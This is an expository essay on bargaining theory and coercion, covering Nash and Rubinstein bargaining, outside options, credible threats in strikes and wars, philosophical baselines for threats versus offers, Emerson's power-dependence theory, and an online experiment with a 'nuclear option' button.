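If A loses 1% of the value of his share with each round of delay and B loses 2%, then δ_A is 0.99, δ_B is 0.98, and A gets about 67. If both lose 1%, A gets slightly more than 50 because he makes the first offer. So the person who loses more from delay gets less, but still gets something.

This gives people a reason to prepare for a dispute before it starts. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund and a firm that builds up stocks of finished goods. Before facing the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board store a year's worth of coal. A strike would then hurt the government less, so the miners had less power, although they could still stop work as before. Poverty weakens a person's bargaining position. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and an employer who knows this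 can take most of the gain from hiring him.

### Holding out and walking away

A party's payoff during a dispute affects the bargain differently from the payoff it would get by leaving for good. Suppose A and B will share 100 a week once they agree, are equally patient, and can exchange offers quickly. If neither gets anything during the dispute, they agree on 50 each.

Now suppose A has another income of 20 a week that stops when the agreement starts. This income works like a disagreement payoff of 20 for A in Nash's rule, so the two settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. A weekly loss of 20 for B until they agree would lead to the same split.

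Suppose instead that A gets nothing during the dispute but could leave for good and earn 20 a week elsewhere. This outside option doesn't help him. If he threatens to leave unless B gives him 60, B can ignore him, because A would be giving up 50 a week to get 20. An outside option of 45 wouldn't help either. Only one worth more than 50 makes a difference, and then B only has to match it.

| A's alternative to agreeing | A's share of 100 |
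|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| 20 a week while the dispute lasts | 60 |
| 20 a week after leaving for good | 50 |
| 60 a week after leaving for good | 60 |

Economists had often used the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, which would give A 60 in the third row and 80 in the fourth. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested that method against the prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would really leave. The second prediction performed well in comparison.

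Muthoo applied the principle to a thief who has stolen a million dollars and a corrupt policeman who has caught him. If the policeman reports the thief, he gets nothing and the thief goes to prison. Suppose prison would be as bad for the thief as losing $600,000. Nash's theory of threats would then give the policeman a bribe of $800,000, because reporting would leave him $600,000 ahead of the thief. Muthoo puts the bribe at $500,000, however long the prison sentence is. Reporting the thief would end the bargaining and leave the policeman with no bribe, so the thief can ignore the threat.

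Muthoo concluded that heavier penalties won't deter crime if all policemen take bribes. But the policeman in the example gains nothing from making an arrest. If he could collect a $600,000 reward for it, the thief would have to pay him at least that much. A policeman who expects to catch many thieves might also report one to frighten the rest. Whether the prison sentence increases his power depends on facts like these, so it can't be determined from the size of the harm alone.

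The two kinds of alternative can apply to the same couple. In Muthoo's account of marriage, a wife who minds quarrelling less than her husband does gets better terms, as long as neither of them would rather divorce than accept those terms. But if the husband would be better off divorced, she has to offer him at least as much as he would get by leaving, and her greater tolerance for quarrels no longer helps her.

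It also matters who can walk away, and when. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared two sets of rules in an experiment. In the "bazaar", only the person who receives an offer can leave. In the "high-tech market", the person who made the offer can also leave after it is rejected. In theory, holding out for a better offer can't pay off in the high-tech market, so whoever proposes first should get much more there than in the bazaar. The results matched the predictions only after Sloof allowed for the many participants who disliked unequal outcomes. A theory of credible threats that assumes people care only about money would therefore have predicted the wrong terms for these participants.

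Even in theory, the outside option principle depends on an assumption about how people respond to the past. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyses a seller with two possible buyers. Suppose one buyer values the object at 100 and the other at 60. The principle predicts a price of 60, because the seller could get up to 60 from the second buyer, which is more than half of 100. This is right if everyone's behaviour depends only on the present situation. If people are very patient and can also react to earlier offers and refusals, any price from 50 to 100 is possible.

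### Strikes, burned money and wars

Deliberate harm can also be credible when players' actions depend on what happened earlier. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) recounts how the economists Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer showed this in 1991 for a union that can go on strike. The union and the firm in their model know everything about each other, so a strike can't reveal information, but the union still strikes in some equilibria.

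For example, each worker produces 100 a week and earns 60 under the old contract, leaving the firm 40. The two sides take turns making offers for a new contract. Until they agree, the workers either work at the old wage or strike, and neither side earns anything during a strike. Both sides care almost as much about next week as about this one.

Suppose first that everyone expects the union never to strike. The firm then has no reason to raise the wage above 60. The union has no reason to strike either, because it would lose a week's pay and the firm would still offer 60.

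Now suppose everyone expects the union to strike whenever the firm rejects a demand for 80. They also expect that if the union ever doesn't strike, the firm will conclude that the union is weak and never pay more than 60. A week's strike costs each member 60 but protects a permanent raise of 20 a week, so the union would go through with it. The firm knows that refusing would cost it a week's profit and that it would have to pay about 80 afterwards anyway, so it agrees to 80 at once and there is no strike.

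The union demands no more than 80 because, at that wage, a week's delay costs each side 20. If the firm rejects the demand, it loses the 20 it would have made that week at the new wage. If the union rejects an offer from the firm, its members work another week at 60 and miss the raise of 20. At a higher wage, delay would cost the union more than the firm, so the union would accept a lower offer.

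Under Nash's theory of threats, the union would get none of this raise. A strike costs each member 60 and the firm only 40, so it would be a bad threat, and the wage would stay at 60. The union does better in the repeated game because it can strike when the firm rejects an offer and keep working when the union rejects one. So an action that hurts A more than B can still be useful to A, if A can choose when to take it.

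The strike can also actually happen. Suppose both sides expect a long strike followed by a wage of 70. If the union goes back to work early, they will settle on 60, and if the firm makes a serious offer early, they will settle on about 80. Both would be better off signing for 70 on the first day, but neither can suggest it without getting a worse settlement. If each week of waiting reduces the value of future wages by 1%, the union would strike for up to 15 weeks to get 70 rather than 60.

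A person who can only destroy money can gain in the same way. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each round of waiting costs each of them 1% of his share. If B rejects A's offer, A can burn a tenth of the money. If they both expect A never to burn any, they split the money about evenly. But if they both expect A to burn a tenth each time B rejects his offer, and to get only about an even split from then on if he ever fails to, A can get about 92. He would rather burn the money than accept an even split, so B believes he will do it and agrees at once.

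Slantchev applied this reasoning to war. In his model, two states bargain over how to divide a flow of benefits, and after each rejected offer both decide whether to fight. He deliberately chose assumptions that favour peace. Fighting brings neither state any direct gain, both prefer peace, and each has full information about the other. The states can remain at peace, each keeping what it has, but there are also equilibria in which they fight for some time and then settle. Each keeps fighting because it expects stopping early to lead to the settlement it likes least.

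The range of possible settlements depends on how much each state can hurt the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be what the two states have in peacetime, and v₁ and v₂ the lowest payoffs that their opponents can force on them in a war. If the states are equally patient and delay costs them little, Slantchev's formulas put state 1's share between

½(s₁ + v₁) and s₁ + ½(s₂ − v₂)

Being able to impose greater costs raises the best settlement a state can get, while being better able to withstand them raises the worst. Suppose each state has 50 in peacetime. In a war, state 2 can hold state 1 down to 10, and state 1 can hold state 2 down to 30. A settlement could then give state 1 anything from 30 to 60. If state 1 acquires weapons that can hold state 2 down to 10, the most it could get rises from 60 to 70, but the least stays at 30. If it instead builds shelters that keep it from falling below 30 in a war,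 the least it could get rises from 30 to 40, but the most stays at 60.

These limits are not exact in every case. *On The Power to Hurt* (Houba and Wen, 2006) gives a counterexample to one of the two cases in Slantchev's proof, which deals with differences in patience, by finding an equilibrium in which one state does even worse than the proof suggested. The error concerns the width of the range, and correcting it makes the outcome, if anything, harder to predict.

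Slantchev illustrates this with the end of the war with Japan. In the summer of 1945, few Japanese leaders thought they could still win, but the army had more than two million armed men and hoped to make an invasion so bloody that the Allies would offer better terms. Slantchev argues that the Soviet declaration of war and the rapid collapse of Japan's army in Manchuria convinced the army's leaders that they could not inflict enough losses. North Vietnam followed a similar strategy with more success. It could not defeat the United States militarily, but it could keep killing American soldiers until the American public wanted to leave.

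The Japanese case fits the broad idea that losing the power to hurt is a reason to settle. It fits the model less well, as Slantchev acknowledges, because Japan's leaders had overestimated what their army could do and then changed their minds, whereas the states in the model make no such mistakes. The effects of the atomic bombs are also hard to separate from those of the Soviet declaration of war, which came in the same week. Almost any history would be consistent with the model, since it allows peace, a short war or a long one.

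Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, showed that bargaining can have many equilibria outside strikes and wars too. In their version of Rubinstein's model, the players play a game in each round of disagreement, which determines their payoffs for that round. Depending on the game, the model can have only one equilibrium or many, some with long delays before agreement.

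There can be many possible bargains because the value to A of hurting B today depends on how B will respond tomorrow, which depends on what B thinks A's action means. Striking is worthwhile if both believe that it shows determination, but not if both believe that it will change nothing. Either belief makes itself true. The capacity to hurt therefore widens the range of possible bargains, but the models don't determine which one people will reach. Nash gets a single answer by assuming that both sides can commit to their threats. Experiments can test whether people actually make concessions to avoid mutual destruction.

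### Inventing new ways to hurt people

People have a reason to get better at hurting others if that ability gets them more in a bargain. Suppose A and B would split 100 evenly, and A builds a machine that can cost B 40 and costs A nothing to use. Nash's formula then gives A 70. A machine that can cost B 200 would give A 150, so B would have to hand over the whole 100 and 50 more of his own. If each machine costs 10 to build, A profits from any machine that can do more than 20 worth of harm. B has the same incentive. If both build equally powerful machines, they split the 100 evenly again, and each is 10 poorer.

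This result is a serious problem if the theory is meant to tell rational people which bargains to accept, because following its advice would make extortion profitable. If the theory is meant to describe power, the result may be unpleasant but true, since extortion is common and states spend a lot on weapons. A defender of Nash's rule can also answer that people usually avoid such threats because they sympathize with each other and don't want to lose the agreements they already have, including laws.

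The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is meant to remove this incentive. Suppose each player has a button that can destroy up to a certain amount of the other's payoff. Under the ROSE value, the buttons don't change what the players get, however unequal the limits are. Under Nash's rule they can, since giving A a button that can destroy 40 of B's payoff raises A's payoff from 50 to 70.

The idea behind it resembles a policy that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested for dealing with people who disagree about what is fair. B can accept some unfair demands, as long as B rejects enough of them that A gains nothing by making them. If B thinks 50 is fair and A demands 60, B can accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. A then gets just under 50 on average and would have done better to ask for 50.

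But once A has made the demand, B would do better to accept every time, which would give him 40, than to accept five-sixths of the time, which gives him about 33. So B needs a way to commit himself to the policy, just as A needs a way to commit himself to a threat, and the policy works only if A believes that B will stick to it.

The ROSE value also has to give up a property that Nash's rule has. Kohlberg and Neyman's five conditions allow only one solution, which rewards threats, so any rule that doesn't reward threats must break at least one of the conditions. In some games the ROSE value gives more than one answer, and the players would have to bargain again over which to use. For more than two players, one version can give a person less than he could have guaranteed himself alone. A later version corrects this, but some thought experiments with conditional threats suggest that the rule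 is still not completely safe from extortion. No one has yet proved that rational bargainers would arrive at the rule by themselves.

Resistance to threats can also leave people with too little when they threaten to withhold something useful. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf he has no use for himself, and he can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE value treats throwing it away as a threat that deserves no reward, so the customer should pay him only about a cent. But the ingredients cost him a dollar, so he can't stay in business on a cent a loaf. He can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, when refusing would save him the dollar. The customer would then have to pay $1.01, or $2.02 if there is a 50% chance she will want the loaf and she pays only when she does.

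## Is refusing to help someone a way of imposing a cost?

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A lets B use a spare tractor for free, which is worth 20 to B. If B would keep the tractor even without an agreement, B's disagreement payoff is 20 and A's is 0, so Nash's rule gives A 40 and B 60. A can get an even split by threatening to take the tractor back if they don't agree, or by leaving B the tractor and threatening to break 20 worth of B's fences, provided that breaking them costs A nothing. Both threats lower B's disagreement payoff to 0, and Nash's rule uses no other information about what A would do to B.

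If refusing to help imposes a cost in the same way as a blow, then bargaining theory applies generally, and banks, employers and trading partners have the same kind of power as robbers. But most people would call the threat to the fences coercion and the threat to take back the tractor hard bargaining, and the law generally treats them differently too.

Refusing to help is also a more limited threat than damage. If A can only refuse, B can't end up worse off than if they had never met, because refusal leaves him with what he would have had without A, and he won't agree to less. Damage can push him much lower, so the threat of it can make him accept less than he would have had without A, as in Kohlberg and Neyman's example, where B ends with 3 instead of 5. But the limit on refusal fails if B has come to rely on A. If B sold his own tractor when A lent him one, losing A's tractor leaves him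 worse off than if A had never helped.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Until the late 1960s, most philosophers used "coercion" to mean force and threats of force, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. John Stuart Mill took a wider view in 1859. He thought public opinion could silence people who depended on the goodwill of others as effectively as the law could, because losing the means of earning a living was as bad as going to prison.

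Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) turned attention to how threats differ from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer is one to make them better off for agreeing. Telling them apart requires a baseline, and Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean either what is likely to happen or what morally ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner beats his slave every day, then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, so the slave owner is making a threat.

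Under this test, a refusal to sell can be a threat. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he won't sell him any more drugs unless the customer beats somebody up. The customer has no moral claim to the drugs, but he could normally buy them and would prefer to keep doing so.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns 800 a week and could earn 600 elsewhere. Her manager tells her to work an unpaid shift every Saturday or lose her job. Working the shift is as bad for her as losing 150 a week, and losing the job would cost her 200, so if she believes him, she is better off complying. In bargaining theory, the manager has power over her, whether or not anyone calls his threat coercion.

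If the baseline is what normally happens, the manager is threatening her, because she could have expected to keep her job without working the shift. A job applicant who hears the same terms is receiving an offer, because turning it down leaves her at 600, where she already was, even though both women are choosing between 650 and 600. If for the past ten years the manager has dismissed everyone who refused the shift, dismissal for refusing has become normal, so on this baseline his demand is no longer a threat. Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*, noticed the same change of baseline among hijacking victims. Given enough time, hostages get used to the idea that they may die, and some thank their captors for letting them live.

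The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is often an unstable baseline. As the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the proposer's contribution. Without the employer's contribution, the worker would have 600, which is what she gets if the manager dismisses her. So on this baseline he is offering her a worse job rather than threatening her.

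A moral baseline gives a third answer, which depends on what she has a right to. If her contract or basic fairness entitles her to keep the job without the shift, the manager is threatening her. If he may dismiss anyone for any reason, he is making an offer. Two people who agree on every fact about the warehouse can therefore disagree about whether he is coercing her if they disagree about workers' rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who defended a moral baseline, accepted that several can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

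David Zimmerman wanted to settle whether wage offers are coercive without first settling what rights people have. *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) describes a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a bad job in a factory there. A second factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman argued that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper is keeping the man from better work on the mainland. By this test, the warehouse manager coerces the worker if he has persuaded other firms not to hire her, but not if better jobs don't exist.

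### Anderson's return to force

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), the philosopher Scott Anderson objects to the starting point of this debate. He calls the view descended from Nozick the "pressure" approach because it identifies coercion with a change in the costs and benefits that B sees. Philosophers who take this approach need a baseline to say whether the change is for the worse. They pay little attention to what A threatens to do or how A became able to do it.

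Anderson prefers the older "enforcement" approach, which starts from police officers, robbers, gangsters and men who use violence to impose themselves sexually. All of them have the power to stop others from acting, by force if necessary, and can either use it directly or make threats that rely on it. Manacling someone is therefore a central case of coercion for Anderson, while most pressure theorists exclude it because a manacled person is not choosing anything. Anderson argues that the pressure approach gets cases right only because it tacitly assumes this difference in power.

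A manager who only stops paying a worker's wages does not closely resemble these central cases. He would be much closer if he locked the warehouse doors or kept her passport. But *Coercion as enforcement* lists economic coercion among the puzzle cases the approach can handle. Anderson allows for threats to use powers other than force if they are strong enough to leave the victim no practical choice. A worker who can take another job at 600 has a choice, but she might not if the town had only one employer.

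Force also backs an ordinary dismissal. If the worker came back on Monday and started work, the manager could call the police to remove her. He can refuse her the job because the state will enforce his refusal. Bargaining theory leaves out this enforcement when it takes the 800 and the 600 as given.

Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, gives a reason not to judge how much power someone has by whether they make a threat. In one of his cases, a boss would ordinarily dismiss an underperforming worker, but tells her she can stay if she sleeps with him. In another, the inventor of a cure for a fatal disease refuses payment and will treat a patient only if the patient beats up the inventor's rival. Each victim has gained an option and may be glad of it, but Lovett thinks the boss and the inventor do the same kind of wrong as someone who threatens violence, because each puts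 another person in his power.

So the baseline affects whether A is coercing B, and may affect how angry B gets, but the warehouse worker stands to lose 200 whichever baseline we use. A theory of power is more useful if it states its baseline and distinguishes withheld benefits from imposed costs. The manager is withholding a benefit if the baseline is having no employer, and imposing a cost if the baseline is last week. The same choice of baseline arises when a priest denies someone the sacraments. The distinction would also matter for prediction if people respond differently to punishments and lost rewards, which the sociologist Linda Molm tested in experiments.

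### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power that starts from refusals. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, B depends on A more if B cares more about something A can provide, and less if B can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

P_ab = D_ba

The warehouse worker earns 800 a week and could earn 600 in the next best job, so her dependence is 200 a week. The manager can get her to do anything that costs her less than that. If she could earn 750 elsewhere, her dependence would be 50, and she would refuse the Saturday shift because it costs her more than 50.

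The employer depends on her too. Suppose replacing her would cost the firm 60 a week, which gives it a power advantage of 140 by Emerson's definition. He expected such an imbalance to be unstable because it encourages the stronger side to make demands, but he gave no rule for where the demands would stop. Under Nash's rule, they would stop at 70 in extra work if these losses determine the disagreement payoffs. That figure is too high if her other job is only an outside option, which affects the bargain only when she would really leave.

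Emerson listed four ways in which a relationship can return to balance:

1. B comes to care less about what A provides. The worker might decide that she can live on 600.
2. B finds other sources. She might train for a better job elsewhere.
3. A comes to care more about what B provides. Emerson thought this often happens when the weaker side gives the stronger one prestige, which is cheap to give and which many people value highly.
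4. A loses alternative sources. If all the workers join a union, the manager can no longer replace one with another.

He distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which B's values change so that obeying hurts less. If the worker comes to enjoy Saturdays at the warehouse, she will work the shift more willingly, but she is just as dependent on the manager, who can make a new demand. An observer who sees her obey cheerfully might wrongly conclude that the manager has no power over her.

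A can also gain power without doing anything to B. Emerson imagined two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would gradually dominate B, although A has not threatened B and may not understand what has changed. In Nash's terms, A's disagreement payoff has risen while B's is the same. This is a problem for the claim that power is the ability to impose costs, unless those costs include B's loss when A plays with someone else.

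Emerson reported two experiments that fit the theory. People conformed more to a group if they cared more about it, and less if other groups accepted them. But he thought dependence covered most if not all other forms of power, which makes the term too broad. A robber's victim needs nothing from the robber except to be left alone. Calling this dependence treats inflicting harm as withholding a benefit. The bargaining formula does the reverse by treating a refusal to help as a harm.

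Emerson's theory also includes third parties. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the faculty supports the demand. If the dean tried to penalise the professor for refusing to polish his car, the faculty would side with the professor. Emerson concluded that authority is power that a coalition both supports and limits. The dean's ability to impose costs therefore depends on what he demands.

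### Partners who are hard to replace

Economists have recently applied similar reasoning to states. The Hoover Institution's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) is about how dominant powers such as the United States and China influence other countries by threatening to suspend trade or financial services. Unlike Anderson, it calls such threats "coercion" even if they involve no force.

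These powers are hard to replace partly because trading with them is useful. As more countries use the same financial system, it becomes cheaper and better, and the alternatives become poorer substitutes. A country gains by joining, but if the dominant power later shuts it out, it could end up worse off than if it had never joined, like the farmer who sold his own tractor. A refusal can therefore do the kind of harm that would otherwise require an attack.

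The power to refuse grows faster than market share. If the share of an input that a country buys from the dominant power rises from 50% to 55%, a cutoff leaves it with 45% of its supply instead of 50%. But if the share rises from 90% to 95%, a cutoff leaves it with 5% instead of 10%, half as much. The paper's estimates suggest that countries could therefore get much of the security they want by finding other suppliers for a few key inputs. By these estimates, American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

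Finding other suppliers, Emerson's second way of restoring balance, harms other countries in a way his theory doesn't include. Each country makes itself safer by relying less on the dominant power, but it also makes the shared system less useful to everyone else. If many countries do this without coordinating, they break up world trade and finance more than is good for them.

### Is buying bread an exercise of power?

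Baldwin argued that exchange is a type of power. Suppose A wants a loaf of bread from B, a shopkeeper. A could pull out a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the label, which is usually the option that leaves him best off. Whichever he does, if B hands over the loaf, A has got B to do something B would not otherwise have done, which is power by Dahl's definition.

The sociologist Peter Blau had reserved "power" for punishments and "exchange" for rewards. He thought we should not confuse a customer who buys a ring with a gangster who takes it at gunpoint. Baldwin replied that we can distinguish rewards from punishments and still treat both as ways to influence people. "Your money or your life" sounds like the opposite of trade when a robber says it, but more like a proposed exchange when a doctor says it to a patient who will die without an expensive operation.

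He also did not think it helpful to say that power makes people act against their will while exchange is voluntary. Most professors would refuse to work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour but would do it for a million. Whether they are "willing" depends on the price, which A is trying to change.

Treating power as exchange has two limits. First, if A secretly turns up the heating and B takes off his sweater, A has influenced B, but they have exchanged nothing. Second, without a common unit like money, it can be impossible to say who has more power. Baldwin saw no general way to compare, for example, A's ability to get B to play the piano with B's ability to get A to rake the yard. Nash's rule with money payments avoids this difficulty by assuming that both sides value everything on the same scale.

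If Baldwin is right, the claim that power is the ability to impose costs leaves out power exercised through rewards, unless withheld benefits count as costs. A rich man who pays people to do what he wants has power over them in Dahl's sense. They would lose something if he stopped paying, but he doesn't have to make anyone worse off than they were before he started.

### Who makes the rules

Unequal bargaining can also shape the rules under which people later bargain. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that many social rules are by-products of conflicts over who gets what. If two people must agree on how to share a resource, the one with more to fall back on can hold out for the arrangement he prefers. If this happens often enough between people in similar positions, everyone comes to expect that arrangement, and it becomes a rule. A weaker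 person then follows the rule because he expects everyone else to, even if nobody is threatening him.

Knight's account helps explain why rules may persist even when different ones would produce more. Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, give the example of villages where a few landlords own most of the land, employ the villagers and lend them money. Small farms tend to produce more than large ones, so redistributing the land could increase total output. Suppose it would add 20, split equally between the landlord and the villagers. But villagers with their own land could hold out for better wages and cheaper loans, which would cost the landlord 30. Overall, he would lose 20 and they would gain 40.

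The villagers could compensate the landlord and still be better off, but they have no money to pay him in advance and can't bind themselves not to use their new bargaining power later, so he refuses. In Busch and Muthoo's model, inefficient rules are more likely to survive when bargaining power is very unequal, and less likely when the gain from changing them is large. A researcher who looked only at the wage negotiations would miss this use of the landlord's power.

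### Getting one's way without trying

People can also get what they want because others happen to want the same thing. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, which he defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. He defined "decisiveness" as how much trying increases that probability. If a business group gets its way 70% of the time when it does nothing and 90% of the time when it lobbies, its luck is 0.7 and its decisiveness is 0.2. Its power depends on how much opposition it could overcome if other people's wishes changed. Similarly, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

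Keith Dowding, another political theorist, extended this to whole classes of people. He argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because elected politicians who need a growing economy tend to protect capitalists' interests without being asked. Capitalists may also be powerful, but to find out we have to see whether they can respond when someone challenges those interests.

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, replied that a benefit the same people receive year after year is not luck in any ordinary sense and needs an explanation. Politicians look after investors because investors can damage a government's chances of re-election just by going about their business. Investors have much less influence in some capitalist countries than in others, which Lukes and Haglund attributed to political choices. They also rejected the idea that power requires a deliberate act. A failure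 to act can be an exercise of power if, judged against what was expected, the person could have acted and was responsible for not doing so.

The two sides disagree less about investors once we ask what the government would do if investors could not withdraw their money. If it would raise their taxes, the prospect of withdrawal protects them, and they have power in the bargaining sense, like the bond investors in Chirat and Lojkine's example. If it would keep taxes low anyway, because its members believe in low taxes, investors are lucky in Barry's sense. Lukes and Haglund would add that powerful people may have helped to shape those beliefs. That may be so, but they also accept that we always have to show that someone has power and can't assume it because they benefit.

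Stefano Guzzini, a scholar of international relations, raised a related difficulty in *Structural Power* (1993). Analyses of bargains between states can miss unintended effects and rules that favour some states before any bargaining starts. If the United States raises interest rates to control inflation at home, debtor countries may have to cut their spending. The United States has then imposed a cost on them without bargaining. Whether this is power over the debtors depends on the definition. By Dahl's definition it may be, since they act differently as a result. But the United States has made no demand, so there is no negotiation in which bargaining theory would predict a better deal for it.

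### The mugger, the mayor and the emperor

A mugger who points a gun at a mayor can hurt him badly, yet it seems odd to say that the mugger is the more powerful of the two. Lovett raises this as an objection to his own view that coercion is wrong because it gives one person power over another. He answers that we have to judge power at a particular time. While the mugger is pointing the gun, he has more power over the mayor than the mayor has over him, however much influence the mayor has during the rest of the year. Bargaining theory can accept this answer, because its calculations always concern a particular bargain. So a person's power in one encounter is poor evidence of his power in general.

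Lovett also explains why the mugger has less power before he draws the gun, although he could draw it at any time. A mugger risks going to prison, facing retaliation and killing someone. Once he has drawn the gun, he has taken most of these risks, and making the mayor dance as well would add little to them. A king who can execute anyone without consequences faces no such risks, so announcing a threat to his jester adds almost nothing to his power.

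The LessWrong dispute over Wentworth's essay is about whether dominance is separate from bargaining power. Wentworth describes dominance as an instinct, shared by humans and other animals, that helps them avoid costly fights. It produces a ranking, so if Bob backs down to Alice and Carol backs down to Bob, Carol also backs down to Alice. Bargaining power is the ability to get things from others in trade, which in practice mostly means money. The commenter who defined dominance as the credible ability and willingness to impose targeted costs saw the two as different but convertible, since a robber uses a gun to get money and a rich man can use money to buy a gun. Wentworth replied that a definition wide enough to cover every conflict no longer matches what people mean by dominance, and that "conflict" would be a clearer word for it.

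Nash's formula supports one of the commenter's points, since a gun changes the disagreement payoffs and so gives its owner bargaining power. But bargaining theory doesn't predict the ranking that Wentworth describes, which is a separate claim about behaviour. Emerson observed that power relations often fail to form a consistent ranking, because each depends on what two particular people need from each other. For example, a secretary may be able to get her way with a director who gets his way with everyone else.

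The disagreement also led the two to expect different things of more capable agents, including future AI systems. Wentworth thought they would rely little on dominance, because markets and other arrangements coordinate large numbers of agents better than hierarchies do. The commenter expected dominance to remain crucial because defence, law and taxation rest on it. Another participant pointed out that an emperor can severely punish a few people as a warning to the rest but can't punish everyone, so his power might fail if his subjects could coordinate against him.

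## Do people who can hurt others get better deals?

Theorists disagree about how much a threat is worth if it would hurt the person who carries it out. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested such a threat on 742 people recruited online in the United States.

In each round, two strangers had 60 seconds to agree on how to divide 100 tokens. They could send each other proposals but no messages, and the rules prohibited an even split so that nobody could settle on it without bargaining. If they didn't agree, each received a fallback payment that both knew in advance. Participants played 11 rounds with changing partners and fallbacks between 30 and 60. In some rounds, the two fallbacks added up to less than 100, so the pair gained by agreeing. In the others, they added up to 100 or more, so agreeing left the pair's total unchanged or reduced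 it.

The experiment had three versions. The first worked as just described. In the second, one member of each pair, the holder, could press a red button if the talks failed. Pressing it cut the partner's payment to 0 and the holder's to 9. In the third, the holder had to arm the button before pressing it, and arming it during the talks made a red frame flash on the partner's screen. Partners didn't find out until the end of the experiment whether a holder had pressed the button, so holders couldn't build a reputation for pressing it.

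The button did not make its holders richer. In the second version, holders earned an average of 0.6 tokens less than they would have without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while their partners lost 2.5 tokens. In the third version, holders gained about 0.2 tokens and their partners lost about 3.9.

Some of the loss came from pressing the button. About 85% of holders never pressed it, but holders as a group pressed it after roughly one in ten failed negotiations. They were most likely to press it when the partner's fallback was 60 and their own was 30, because that was when it hurt the partner most and themselves least.

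The rest came mainly from bad agreements. When agreeing would leave the pair with less in total, pairs without a button still agreed about 25% of the time. This rate rose by 10 percentage points with the button and by 24 points when the holder had to arm it. In one such case, where the partner's fallback was 60 and the holder's was 50, partners lost 6 to 9 tokens on average and holders lost about 1. When the pair could gain by agreeing, the button made no significant difference to how often they agreed.

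### What a doubtful threat is worth

Nash's theory predicts how much the button would be worth to a holder who was certain to press it. Pressing it leaves him 9 tokens ahead of his partner, so he should get 50 plus half of 9, or 54.5. If the fallbacks are 60 for the partner and 30 for the holder, then without the button he is 30 behind and should get 50 minus half of 30, or 35, so the button should be worth 19.5 tokens. The table compares predictions like this one with the results in the four cases where the holder had most to gain or where the two fallbacks were lowest.

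| Fallbacks (partner, holder) | Holder's gain if certain to press | Actual gain, button ready | Actual gain, button needs arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 60, 40 | 14.5 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| 40, 30 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 30, 30 | 4.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The theory correctly predicts the order of the gains in the version with arming, where holders gained most when their partners had the most to lose. Its predicted amounts are badly wrong. In the seven other cases, it predicts a gain of 4.5 or none at all, but the average change for holders ranged from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 0.5.

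Doubt about the threat explains much of the shortfall. If the holder presses the button with probability p, the button's predicted value in the first row is 19.5 × p. On average, participants guessed before playing that holders would press it after 17% of failed talks, or 24% if they had to arm it first. At 25%, the button would be worth about 5 tokens in the first row, and holders gained 1.8 and 6.7. A theory that allows for doubt therefore comes much closer to these results than one that treats the threat as certain or empty.

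Even without a button, the participants split the tokens more evenly than Nash's rule predicts, so doubt doesn't explain everything. A person with a fallback of 30 facing someone with 60 got about 40 tokens, while the rule predicts 35. When people lean towards equal shares, any advantage, including the ability to hurt others, has less effect on the split.

Holders could make the threat more vivid by arming the button, and 57% of them did so at least once. Pairs agreed less often when the holder had armed it, but this may be because holders tended to arm it after receiving unusually low offers. Their partners then offered about 8 tokens more, though arming may not explain the whole increase, since offers also tend to rise as time runs out.

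When Heinicke and colleagues asked participants why people would press the button, 44% thought the main reason was anger. But when button holders explained their own use of it, 29% named retaliation, 26% curiosity and 22% anger. The results may not apply elsewhere, because people playing for a few dollars may press a button out of curiosity, but hardly anyone would start a divorce or a trade war for that reason. The experiment also assigned the button at random, and other bargaining experiments suggest that people exploit a strong position more fully if they have earned it.

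### Threats that are profitable to carry out

If doubt is what weakens a threat, the threat should work much better when the person making it would profit from carrying it out. In *External Threat as Coercion*, the sociologists Emanuelson and Willer compared experiments that varied this. One person, the coercer, faced five others, who each received 10 points at the start of every round and could give the coercer as many as they liked. The coercer could then punish up to two of them, who lost all their remaining points.

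In one version, the coercer kept those points and gave up 1 point per punishment, so punishing someone who had paid nothing earned him 9 points. In another version, the points disappeared, so he lost 1 point per punishment and gained nothing.

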